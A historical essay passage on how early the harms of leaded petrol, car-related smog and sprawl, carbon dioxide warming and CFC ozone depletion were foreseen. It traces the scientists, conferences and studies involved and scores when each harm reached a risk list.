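Five of the 49 workers who processed tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died between 26 and 30 October 1924. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other symptoms of severe poisoning. Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at plants run by DuPont and General Motors. So many men at the DuPont plant had snatched at imaginary insects that the workers called it "the House of the Butterflies". Newspapers called the product "looney gas", and New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned its sale.

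These men had worked with the concentrated liquid, so their deaths were little evidence of the danger from car exhaust. But the deaths led people to treat leaded petrol as a risk, which Clark's letter about street dust had not done two years earlier. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary results indicating that the exhaust was safe, and several prominent scientists immediately criticised them. The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925.

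The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the arguments. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give up a sure way to save petroleum because some animals had died in some experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, opposed it and calculated how much lead people would inhale on a busy street. He and a colleague had measured carbon monoxide in New York's traffic at about one part in 10,000 of air. Exhaust from leaded petrol would contain about 1 milligram of lead for every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide. In ten hours on a busy street, a man would breathe four or five thousand litres of air, containing up to half a litre of carbon monoxide and roughly half a milligram of lead. By one toxicologist's estimate, a milligram a day was almost certain to cause clear symptoms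 of poisoning. Garage workers would breathe in much more lead than people on the street, and many house painters and typesetters already had lead in their bodies.

The best argument against a ban was that nobody outside the industry seemed to be ill. Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, said that 27 months of sales should have produced some suspected poisonings. Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in the statistics of large cities that justified a ban.

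Henderson replied that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case. In Danbury, Connecticut, hat makers with mercury poisoning shook so badly that they couldn't lift a glass of water to drink, and the local doctors failed to diagnose it. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial lead poisoning, added that lead acted slowly and seldom produced striking symptoms. A factory owner could at least take precautions, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find something other than lead. Kettering had already told the meeting that alcohol and some other fuels could run at high compression without knocking, though he did not think that solved the problem for ordinary petrol.

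*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from the month before in which Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. By 1936 about 90% of the petrol sold in the United States contained lead.

### Seven months and 252 men

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of distinguished scientists to report by January. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) arranged a study of 252 men in Ohio, where some drivers had been using leaded petrol since 1923. The study compared 77 drivers who used leaded petrol with 36 who did not, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it with 21 who did not. Another 61 men, who worked in dusty lead plants, were included to check that the tests could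 detect lead poisoning. The study was well designed for its time. The examiners did not know which group each man belonged to, and they measured the lead in his faeces and looked for the speckled red blood cells that lead can cause.

The two groups of drivers had almost identical results. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed a little more lead than those who used ordinary petrol. About 15% of them had more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash in their faeces, compared with 6% of the ordinary-petrol garage workers and over 80% of the men from the lead plants. None of the men using leaded petrol had clear signs of lead poisoning. On 17 January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided the states regulated it.

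The committee knew that its study had shown little. The men had been exposed for about two years, all of them were healthy enough to work, and the study included no children. The group was also too small to reveal a modest rise in a common disease. In a hypothetical example, if lead had raised the men's death rate by a tenth, from 10 to 11 per thousand a year, the expected number of deaths among 77 drivers over two years would have risen from 1.5 to 1.7.

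The report was fairly accurate about what could go wrong. The committee warned that small amounts of stored lead might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and that wider use might bring dangers it had not been able to study. It urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General, but this never happened. Sales resumed, and for the next forty years the companies that sold the lead paid for most of the research on it.

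### A clean laboratory

Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director, did most of this work. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes how Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that these men had been near the additive all day, Kehoe tested Mexican villagers and found lead in them too, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes. Henderson had pointed out a similar flaw at the 1925 conference, where Kehoe admitted that lead dust from stored cans had contaminated the control animals in an experiment as well as the exposed ones.

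Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found widespread lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth. Lead kept turning up where it shouldn't have been, so Patterson built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to measure the tiny amounts the work required. Caltech's *Lead*, from October 1965, reports that the mix of lead isotopes was the same in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow from a remote mountain, but different in prehistoric sea-floor sediment. Patterson calculated that people carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, so the levels Kehoe called normal were typical but not natural. The average American's blood contained 0.25 parts per million, and doctors recognised poisoning from about 0.5.

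When a journal editor asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, Kehoe recommended publishing it so that readers could see how bad it was. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute let Patterson's contracts lapse after he turned down research money from the Ethyl Corporation. The Surgeon General told a Senate hearing in 1966 that low doses of lead might harm children and pregnant women, and on 23 February 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in petrol to protect health, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, in 2021.

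Henderson's estimate that a person could breathe in 500 micrograms of lead a day now looks much too high for most people, though he had in mind someone who spent ten hours in heavy traffic. By Patterson's figures, a city dweller absorbed about 10 micrograms a day from the air, which means breathing in about 30 if the lungs absorb about a third of what they take in. Henderson was still right about the danger, because lead does harm at much lower doses than anyone in 1925 believed.

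The number of deaths from leaded petrol is uncertain. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021). That is ten times the lead deaths that Miner and colleagues attribute to cars in 2019, though the UN estimate is for a world that never gave up the fuel. Lead would have had to kill 1.2 million people a year for 45 years to match the lower estimate for crashes, and for much of the century there were far fewer people and cars. Crashes are therefore probably still the dominant harm, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests.

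### Smog and spreading cities

In the early 1940s a haze that stung people's eyes began to settle over Los Angeles. Officials first blamed a synthetic rubber plant and then targeted factory smoke and sulphur, but the haze kept coming back. Around 1952 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out that sunlight was turning nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel, much of both from cars, into ozone, which irritates the lungs.

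People had complained about exhaust fumes for decades, but they meant the smell or the carbon monoxide. Acting on those complaints would have meant airing out garages and adjusting engines to burn fuel more completely, which reduces unburned fuel but can increase nitrogen oxides. Photochemical smog scores as "unstated" at both dates. Officials spent a long time searching in the wrong places, which is good evidence that nobody had given them a description to work from.

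In *Anticipations* (1901), H. G. Wells expected cities to spread as railways, telephones and private motor carriages freed people from living near their work. He thought that by 2000 a Londoner would be able to live almost anywhere in England south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. He mostly liked the idea and said little about people without cars, whom sprawl cuts off from jobs, shops and friends. Sprawl was therefore "stated but unlisted" by 1901. Organised opposition in Britain began in 1926, when campaigners founded the Council for the Preservation of Rural England. This was just too late to change the second score.

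| Harm | By 1901 | By 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash deaths (dominant harm) | listed | listed |
| Dust, noise and frightened horses | listed | listed |
| Lead from exhaust | unstated | listed |
| Photochemical smog | unstated | unstated |
| Urban sprawl | stated but unlisted | stated but unlisted |

The first score for lead means little, since leaded petrol did not exist in 1901. If leaded petrol is treated as a separate product, its introduction ends in 1933, and lead still scores as "listed" because the rule requires only that a harm was on the risk list by then. But the official advice in 1933 was that the government had looked into leaded petrol and found no reason to ban it.

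## Predictions of warming from coal and oil, from 1856

Coal-fired power stations and petrol engines both release carbon dioxide, which warms the planet. The death tolls for electricity and the car do not include this effect. Scientists had described how the gas causes warming before the first power station opened, and by 1896, when few people had seen a car, they had roughly estimated the amount of warming.

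### Foote's cylinders

Eunice Foote, an American amateur scientist, filled 30-inch cylinders with different gases, put a thermometer in each and stood them in the sun. David Morrow's *Eunice Foote* reports that ordinary air reached 106°F and carbon dioxide 125°F. The carbon dioxide also stayed hot for a long time after Foote took it out of the sun, according to the American Physical Society. In a paper presented at a scientific meeting in August 1856, Foote wrote that an atmosphere of the gas "would give to our earth a high temperature".

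The experiment showed how gases warm in sunshine, but the greenhouse effect depends on infrared radiation. Sunlight passes through air fairly easily and warms the ground, which gives off infrared. Some gases absorb this infrared and so slow the loss of heat to space. From 1859 John Tyndall, a physicist in London, measured how much infrared different gases absorb, and found that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb far more than oxygen or nitrogen. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, quotes an 1861 lecture in which Tyndall suggested that changes in such gases might explain "all the mutations of climate which the researches of geologists reveal". Foote and Tyndall were both thinking about the distant past, and neither suggested that burning coal would warm the Earth.

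### Arrhenius's tedious calculations

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. His colleague Arvid Högbom, a geologist, had argued that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air could have varied greatly over geological time, and Arrhenius calculated how such changes would affect the temperature. The work took most of 1895 and somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations.

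In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid* (1896), Arrhenius estimated how much infrared carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb. He used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of heat from the moon, whose rays pass through more air when it is low in the sky, and compared readings taken at different angles. He then calculated how much the ground would warm if carbon dioxide rose and water vapour stayed the same. Because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, he increased the water vapour to match and calculated again. He did this for each season and for each band of latitude from 70° north to 60° south.

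Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause 5 to 6°C of warming. He expected more warming towards the poles than at the equator, more in winter than in summer in most places, and more at night than by day. Later measurements have broadly confirmed these patterns, at least in the northern hemisphere.

Arrhenius also noticed that equal multiplications of carbon dioxide produce roughly equal additions of temperature. Increasing the gas to 1.5 times its level gave about 3.4°C. Another 3.4°C required multiplying by 1.5 again, to about 2.25 times the original level. In modern notation:

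warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one, and S is the warming from each doubling.

The paper does not predict warming from coal. It quotes Högbom's estimate that the 500 million tons of coal then burned each year added about a thousandth as much carbon dioxide as the air already held, and that limestone formation removed just as much. But in a popular lecture in Stockholm in February 1896, Arrhenius estimated how long burning coal would take to double the carbon dioxide in the air. His estimate was apparently 500 years if the ocean absorbed none of the added gas, and 3,000 years if it absorbed five-sixths. (Crawford reverses the two figures, but absorption by the ocean can only slow the rise.) Arrhenius predicted that the doubling would cause 3 to 4°C of warming, which would let distant descendants "live under a warmer sky and in a less harsh environment".

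### Ångström's tube

In 1900 Knut Ångström, a physicist at Uppsala, raised a seemingly fatal objection to the carbon dioxide theory. An assistant had passed infrared through a tube of carbon dioxide. When the assistant removed a third of the gas, the amount of radiation getting through hardly changed. The gas already seemed to be absorbing nearly all it could, and water vapour absorbed at many of the same wavelengths. If so, adding carbon dioxide to the air would do almost nothing. Most meteorologists accepted this for half a century. As late as 1951, a standard American reference book reported that scientists had abandoned the theory for this reason.

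The mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single sheet of gas. Layer after layer of air absorbs infrared and emits it again, until the radiation reaches a height where too little gas remains above to stop it from escaping. Adding carbon dioxide raises this height. Air higher up is colder and radiates less, so the Earth loses less heat than it receives and warms until the two balance again.

By modern estimates, doubling carbon dioxide raises the average height from which heat escapes to space by about 150 metres. Air cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre of height, so the surface must warm by about 1°C. Extra water vapour, melting snow and changes in cloud raise the total to about 3°C. Absorption was also incomplete. The gas absorbs most strongly at the centre of a band of wavelengths and more weakly towards the edges. Each doubling widens the blocked part of the band by about the same amount,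 which is why the rule is logarithmic.

Arrhenius had already come close to the answer. In his 1896 paper, he considered a version of the model in which heat escapes from a layer about 15 kilometres up, roughly 42°C colder than the layer that absorbs it. This changed the result by only about 2%, so he went back to the simpler formula.

### From Callendar to the White House

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, revived the theory. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that people had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that most of it was still there. He calculated how much warming this should cause, then used weather station records to show that the world had been getting warmer. His land temperature record agrees well with modern ones, as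 the climate scientist Ed Hawkins explains on the blog Climate Lab Book.

Callendar's method implied about 2°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, lower than the modern estimate but closer to it than Arrhenius's first figure. He still expected little warming because he assumed that fuel use would hardly grow. World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022) gives his projection for the twenty-first century as 0.39°C, about a third of the warming that had occurred by 2022. He also thought the change would be welcome, since it would help farmers at the northern edge of cultivation and "the return of the deadly glaciers should be delayed indefinitely" (quoted in Raw Story's *How the burning of fossil fuels was linked to a warming world*).

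In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used an early computer to calculate how infrared passes through each layer of the atmosphere, which answered Ångström's objection. He calculated a warming of 3.6°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. The next year Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, explained why the sea absorbs carbon dioxide less readily than Arrhenius had thought. Because of the chemistry of seawater, a 10% rise in the carbon dioxide in the air increases the carbon dissolved at the surface by only about 1%. Charles Keeling began continuous measurements on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, and within a few years they left no doubt that the concentration in the air was rising.

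In an official report in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers said they expected about 25% more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by 2000 (the rise was nearer 15%) and warned that the resulting changes in climate could be "deleterious from the point of view of human beings". They did not propose burning less fuel, and the only remedy they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the ocean.

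### Checking the sums

All Our Yesterdays' *December 11, 1895* (2022) puts carbon dioxide at 295 parts per million in 1895 and about 419 in 2022. The ratio is 1.42, and log₂(1.42) is about 0.51, so the rise amounts to roughly half a doubling. The predicted warming is therefore about half of S:

| Estimate | S (°C per doubling) | Warming from 295 to 419 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 5.5 | 2.8°C |
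| Arrhenius, 1908 | 4 | 2.0°C |
| Callendar, 1938 | 2 | 1.0°C |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 2021 | 3 | 1.5°C |

The world warmed by about 1.2°C over this period. This is less than the modern figure in the table because S includes the warming that occurs over centuries as the oceans heat up. Other gases such as methane also warm the planet, and haze from burning fuel offsets part of the warming. Arrhenius's first estimate was about twice the modern one, which is impressive given that Langley, whose data he used, had warned that there was "no conclusion which we are absolutely sure of".

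Arrhenius was much less accurate about how quickly the warming would come. *Worlds in the Making* (1908), his popular book, lowered his estimate of the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide to 4°C and said that industry might change the air noticeably within "a few centuries". By then, coal burning was adding carbon dioxide equal to a seven-hundredth of the amount in the air each year, and Arrhenius still thought the sea absorbed five-sixths of that. On those figures, a doubling at a constant rate would have taken 4,200 years.

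But a footnote in the same book shows that coal use grew from 510 million tons in 1890 to 890 million in 1904, or about 4% a year. If that growth had continued, the doubling would have taken only about 130 years. This estimate would have been much closer to the truth, partly because two errors offset each other. Fuel use later grew more slowly than that, but the sea and plants together absorbed only about half of the emissions. The estimate would have required no new physics in 1908, though it would have been bold to predict more than a century of steady growth in coal use.

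Misjudging the speed probably made the warming easier to welcome. Three or four degrees over 3,000 years is about 0.1°C a century, which is slow enough for people to move farms and harbours. The recent rate is about 0.2°C a decade, about 20 times as fast. Arrhenius and Callendar also had in mind the danger of another ice age, since a cooling of 4 or 5°C had once put Sweden under ice.

### Exxon's projections

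By the late 1970s, fossil fuel companies were making their own forecasts of warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found 16 temperature projections in internal memos and published papers that the company's scientists wrote between 1977 and 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that the scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic partners.

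The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of 18 academic and government projections from about the same period. Ten of the 16 (63%) matched the observed temperatures within the margin of error, and the share was as high as 83% on other tests. The earliest projection was too high. Supran and colleagues also calculated an average skill score of 67%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming a constant temperature. The company's scientists expected the human effect to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced in 1995 that it had been detected.

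An internal Exxon projection from 1982 implied that the world would be 1.3°C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than with 450. The logarithmic rule gives a difference of 1.2°C if each doubling of carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming. In 2015 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said publicly that nobody really knew how the climate effects of those two concentrations would differ, because the models were not good enough.

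Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to treat their account of the company's motives with care. The projections themselves are easy to check against the temperature record. They show that warming could be predicted decades ahead once scientists had the physics and good measurements. But all of them came after the 1965 report, so they are evidence about failure to act.

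### What satellites could have shown in 1885

*Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) uses climate models to estimate when the human effect on climate would have stood out from natural variation if accurate monitoring of the atmosphere with modern equipment had begun in 1860. The estimate is about 1885, or 1894 if the instruments had covered only the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere.

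The signal was cooling high in the stratosphere. Carbon dioxide traps heat lower down, but in the thin air 25 to 50 kilometres up it mainly helps the air radiate heat to space. Natural temperature swings there are small and have a different pattern. Carbon dioxide rose by only 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, but that would have been enough to make the cooling detectable, according to *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, a Scientific American article by members of the team. Warming in the lower atmosphere, where people live, would not have been detectable until after 1950.

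This thought experiment is generous, because nobody knew the stratosphere existed until about 1902, and nobody predicted this pattern of warming below and cooling above until 1967. An observer in 1885 with perfect thermometers would have seen the upper air cooling slightly, with no obvious reason to worry.

### An effect that people welcomed

No one is known to have said before electricity's 1892 cut-off that burning coal would warm the Earth, so warming scores as "unstated" for electricity. Foote and Tyndall had given their readers no reason to burn less coal. Arrhenius's lecture came in time for the car's first cut-off, in 1901. He was talking about coal, but burning petrol produces the same gas, so the car gets the more favourable score, as doubtful cases do.

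By 1925 the idea had reached a wider public. In October 1902 an Alabama newspaper, the *Selma Morning Times*, ran a notice headed "Hint to Coal Consumers", which the Zinn Education Project reproduces. It attributed to Arrhenius a theory that coal would heat the Earth nearly to boiling point and wipe out humanity in a few tens of thousands of years. The notice described a harm, but a short item in a local paper isn't enough to put it on the risk list, and the harm was too distant to seem urgent. In 1912 *Popular Mechanics*, which had many more readers, reported that coal was warming the air and that the effect might be considerable in a few centuries, but it did not suggest that this was bad.

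| Warming from carbon dioxide | End of introduction | Mass use |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | unstated (1892) | stated but unlisted (1925) |
| Automobile | stated but unlisted (1901) | stated but unlisted (1925) |

The scoring rule affects the result for warming more than for any other harm. People foresaw warming in 1896 if a correct description of the effect is enough, but not until about 1965 if someone in authority had to call it a danger. The test of the believing reader favours the later date, because *Worlds in the Making* presented warming as beneficial and a reader who fully believed it would have burned more coal. Warming also counts under two technologies, and much of its damage is still to come, so a ranking by past harm cannot yet show whether it will overtake coal smoke or road crashes.

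## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer, from 1930 to 1987

Nobody is known to have described the main harm of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, until 1974, when factories had been making them for more than forty years. By contrast, scientists described global warming decades before anyone in authority called it a danger. CFCs are small molecules that contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The two most common were CFC-11 (CCl₃F) and CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂).

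### A safer refrigerator

Refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or dimethyl ether, chemicals that could poison a family, catch fire or explode if the pipes leaked. The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had made CFC-11 in 1891, but *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) reports that he saw no commercial use for it because it was so unreactive. In 1928 General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, began looking for a better refrigerant. Thomas Midgley, who had led the work on leaded petrol, chose CFCs. In 1930 he inhaled a lungful of CFC-12 in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, to show that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable.

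Safety assessments of refrigerants covered the dangers of a leak. In 1933 Underwriters Laboratories compared the "life, fire, and explosion hazards" of the common ones and put CFC-12 in its least toxic group. These hazards were sensible to check, and CFCs did make kitchens safer. The comparison gave people good reason to switch to CFCs quickly.

Manufacturers later used CFCs to blow foam, clean parts, put out fires and propel the contents of spray cans. Spray cans, which released the gas straight into the air, used over two thirds of all CFCs in the 1960s and 1970s. Production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974, doubling roughly every five and a half years.

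### Where an inert gas goes

Most gases don't stay in the lower atmosphere for long. *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (Rowland and Molina, 2001) describes three common ways they are removed. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and oxidising chemicals attack many of the rest. CFCs are transparent, don't dissolve in water and don't react with the oxidising chemicals. The inertness that made them safe to breathe also meant that nothing near the ground would destroy them.

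CFCs last until they drift up into the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometres up, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart. Air moves slowly between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, so a CFC-11 molecule lasts about 50 years on average and a CFC-12 molecule about 100. At that rate, about 60% of the CFC-12 released in 1974 was still in the air fifty years later.

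### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. In the stratosphere it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer. In 1930 the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman worked out how sunlight creates and maintains this layer:

- O₂ + ultraviolet → O + O. Short-wave ultraviolet splits an ordinary oxygen molecule.
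- O + O₂ → O₃. Each free atom joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone.
- O₃ + ultraviolet → O₂ + O. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet and breaks up, but the free atom usually makes ozone again.
- O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂. Now and then a free atom hits an ozone molecule, and both turn back into ordinary oxygen.

The amount of ozone depends on how fast sunlight splits oxygen and how often free atoms collide with ozone. Those collisions are fairly rare, so a substance that offers an easier way to get rid of ozone can lower the total a great deal. Chlorine does this. Taking CFC-12 as the example:

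- CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet → CClF₂ + Cl. Ultraviolet knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule.
- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide.
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂. A free oxygen atom takes that oxygen away again.

These reactions remove one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom, and leave the chlorine atom free to react again. It can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound that sinks and washes out in the rain. A few parts per billion of chlorine can therefore deplete ozone, which is present at a few parts per million.

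### The dispute over supersonic aircraft

Concern about the ozone layer began with the supersonic airliners that several countries were developing in the 1960s, which would fly in the stratosphere. Chemists had also noticed that Chapman's reactions alone would produce more ozone than there really was, so something else had to be removing it.

Scientists first suspected that water vapour in aircraft exhaust would destroy ozone by producing a reactive fragment called hydroxyl, but natural sources turned out to produce far more. In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that nitrogen oxides were destroying ozone. The next year Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, warned that exhaust from supersonic aircraft would add to them. The American press covered the dispute heavily, especially once physiologists pointed out that less ozone would mean more skin cancer. The dispute also helped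 persuade Congress to create the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. The large fleets Johnston had in mind never flew, mostly because of cost and noise, so his forecast was never tested.

The dispute gave chemists a reason to study what else might reach the ozone layer. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out how chlorine reacts with ozone. They were thinking of chlorine from volcanoes and the planned space shuttle, and did not connect it with spray cans.

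### "No conceivable hazard"

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had invented a detector that could find certain gases at a few parts per trillion. *Molina and Rowland* (Christie 2001) reports that his early measurements in rural Ireland showed CFC levels up to twenty times higher when the wind blew from continental Europe than when it came off the Atlantic. Lovelock suggested using CFCs to track air movements, but a British funding panel turned him down because it thought nobody could measure such tiny amounts. He sailed towards Antarctica in 1971 anyway and found CFCs along the whole route, which suggested that almost nothing was removing them.

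In his 1973 paper on the results, Lovelock wrote that the presence of these compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard". SourceWatch's *James Lovelock* calls this "totally wrong", which is fair about ozone, but breathing a few parts per trillion of CFCs would have harmed nobody. Lovelock knew more than anyone about where CFCs went, and he was interested in using them to study the wind.

### Four months of reading

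Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements at a meeting in January 1972 and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. In 1973 he offered the question, among other projects, to a new colleague, Mario Molina. Molina chose it partly because he thought it "very bad manners" to release chemicals without knowing where they would end up. They later learned that other groups had already considered CFCs and concluded that such stable compounds, at such low levels, were nothing to worry about.

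Neither Molina nor Rowland was an atmospheric scientist. According to Schummer, their work took only four months because other scientists had already published all the data. They showed that CFCs would build up in the lower atmosphere, that the stratosphere was the only place where they would break down in significant amounts, and that the chlorine released there would mostly attack ozone because the competing reactions were too slow or soon reversed. In January 1974 they sent a short paper to *Nature*, warning that ozone loss would continue for a "lengthy period" even if production stopped at once.

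Rowland (1987) recalled that the paper, which appeared in June, went "almost unnoticed" until a press conference that September. Molina later said this was no surprise, since he and Rowland were describing an invisible gas, an invisible layer and invisible rays. The world was then making about 6 billion spray cans a year, and Rowland's wife threw out the 15 that the family owned.

Molina and Rowland's prediction was broadly right, but they expected ozone to fall faster than it did because they had left out one reaction that removes chlorine and had used some inaccurate reaction rates. They found some of the errors themselves, realising in 1976 that the compound chlorine nitrate would store some of the chlorine in a harmless form. The National Academy of Sciences had to delay a report on CFCs by about six months to take account of this.

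### What could anyone have known in 1930?

| Piece of the argument | When it became available |
|---|---|
| The structure of CFC-11 | 1891 |
| How sunlight makes and destroys ozone | 1930 |
| Confirmation that the ozone layer protects life | 1934 |
| Laboratory work on how chlorine decomposes ozone | by 1934 |
| Measurements of CFCs in open air | about 1970 |
| The idea that aircraft exhaust could deplete ozone | about 1970 |
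| The chlorine reactions applied to the stratosphere | 1973 |

Andrews's *Better anticipating unintended consequences* gives the date for the layer's protective role. A chemist probably could not have made the prediction in 1930, but by the late 1930s could have made a rough version without any new instrument. If nothing removes a chlorofluorocarbon gas, it must build up and spread, and some of it will reach the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there should free the gas's chlorine, which attacks ozone.

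A chemist in the 1930s could not have said whether chlorofluorocarbons would have a large or trivial effect on the ozone layer. The answer depends on how fast chlorine reacts with ozone in the stratosphere compared with its other reactions there, and some of the published rates were still unreliable in 1974. Anyone estimating emissions in the 1930s would also have been reassured, because refrigerators are sealed and only small leaks would have been expected. The boom in spray cans came after the Second World War.

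Lovelock's detector was useful mainly because it led scientists to ask about the gas. They could have estimated how much was in the air from production figures and the absence of any process that removed it. By about 1970 they mainly lacked a reason to look, and the aircraft dispute and Lovelock's measurements gave them one within a few years. In 1972, according to Andrews, nineteen manufacturers set up a panel to study the ecology of fluorocarbons, but researchers at Irvine made the link with ozone.

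Schummer attributes the long delay to a misunderstanding about chemical knowledge. CFCs are such simple molecules that chemists thought they knew everything important about them, and nobody imagined that depleting ozone could be a chemical property. Risk analysis is little use when "we do not even know yet where to look for risks". He also argues that scientists have a moral duty to search for hazards they did not cause, because often only they can see the danger. He compares this to the duty of a passer-by who can swim to rescue someone drowning in a lake if it takes little sacrifice. He accepts that nobody could test every combination of chemicals, so the search has to start from a suspicion. That makes the duty reasonable for 1972, when a chemist could have found the answer with a few months' reading, but it would have been a lot to expect in 1930.

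### The hole over Antarctica

By the early 1980s the forecasts had become less alarming. A standard model in 1984 predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 4% of the world's ozone. The title of the National Academy's 1982 report referred to ozone "reduction", but the title of its 1984 report referred only to "changes".

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their Halley station was falling steeply every spring. In October 1983 ozone there had dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time. (A hundred Dobson units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level.) Within a couple of years scientists found losses of up to 50% each October over about 15 million square kilometres.

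The common story that NASA's satellite detected the hole years earlier but its software threw the data away is only partly true, according to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. The software flagged readings below 180 units as suspect, because nobody had ever seen ozone that low. When NASA's team processed the October 1983 data in 1984, they noticed the flags and compared the readings with those from an instrument at the South Pole, which wrongly showed a normal 300 units because its operators had read the wrong channels. By December the team trusted the satellite and had submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman published first. A Japanese station had also recorded low ozone in 1982, but few people noticed when the results came out. Farman later said of the decision to look in Antarctica that "when you look back with hindsight it is perfectly obvious".

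The models missed the hole because they included only reactions between gases. In 1974 Molina and Rowland had knowingly left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, since nobody had the data. Over Antarctica these turned out to matter enormously. In winter, winds circling the continent trap air that cools to about −85°C, cold enough for clouds to form even in the dry stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which normally keep chlorine out of action, react on the cloud particles and form chlorine gas (Cl₂). When the sun returns in spring, ordinary visible light splits this gas into chlorine atoms. The sunlight still has too little ultraviolet to make new ozone, or to supply the free oxygen atoms that the usual chlorine loop needs. But chlorine monoxide can also react with itself:

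2 ClO → ClOOCl → 2 Cl + O₂

Visible light drives the second step, so the destruction can continue for weeks while almost nothing replaces the ozone.

Rowland came close to predicting part of this. When someone asked him in 1975 what could make ozone loss worse, he suggested a reaction between hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. An experiment the next year took five minutes, which was too slow to tell whether the reaction mattered. In 1984 he and Haruo Sato repeated it with faster equipment, and the chlorine nitrate disappeared within a second. Adding the reaction to the model raised the eventual ozone loss from 4% to 32%, but there was no evidence yet that the reaction happened in the atmosphere.

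Some scientists thought the ozone hole had natural causes, such as ozone-poor air rising from below or the solar cycle. In 1987, flights over Antarctica in a converted spy plane largely settled the argument. On 23 August the plane's instruments detected a lot of chlorine monoxide but little change in ozone, and by 16 September two thirds of the ozone had gone.

The hole was much deeper and more local than anything predicted in the 1974 paper. But the paper's warning was specific enough to act on, because a reader who fully believed it would have stopped making CFCs, and that would have prevented most of the hole too. The world was also somewhat lucky that industry had chosen chlorine compounds rather than bromine compounds. In his Nobel lecture, Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought bromine compounds could have caused an ozone hole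 everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone was prepared.

### The Montreal Protocol and after

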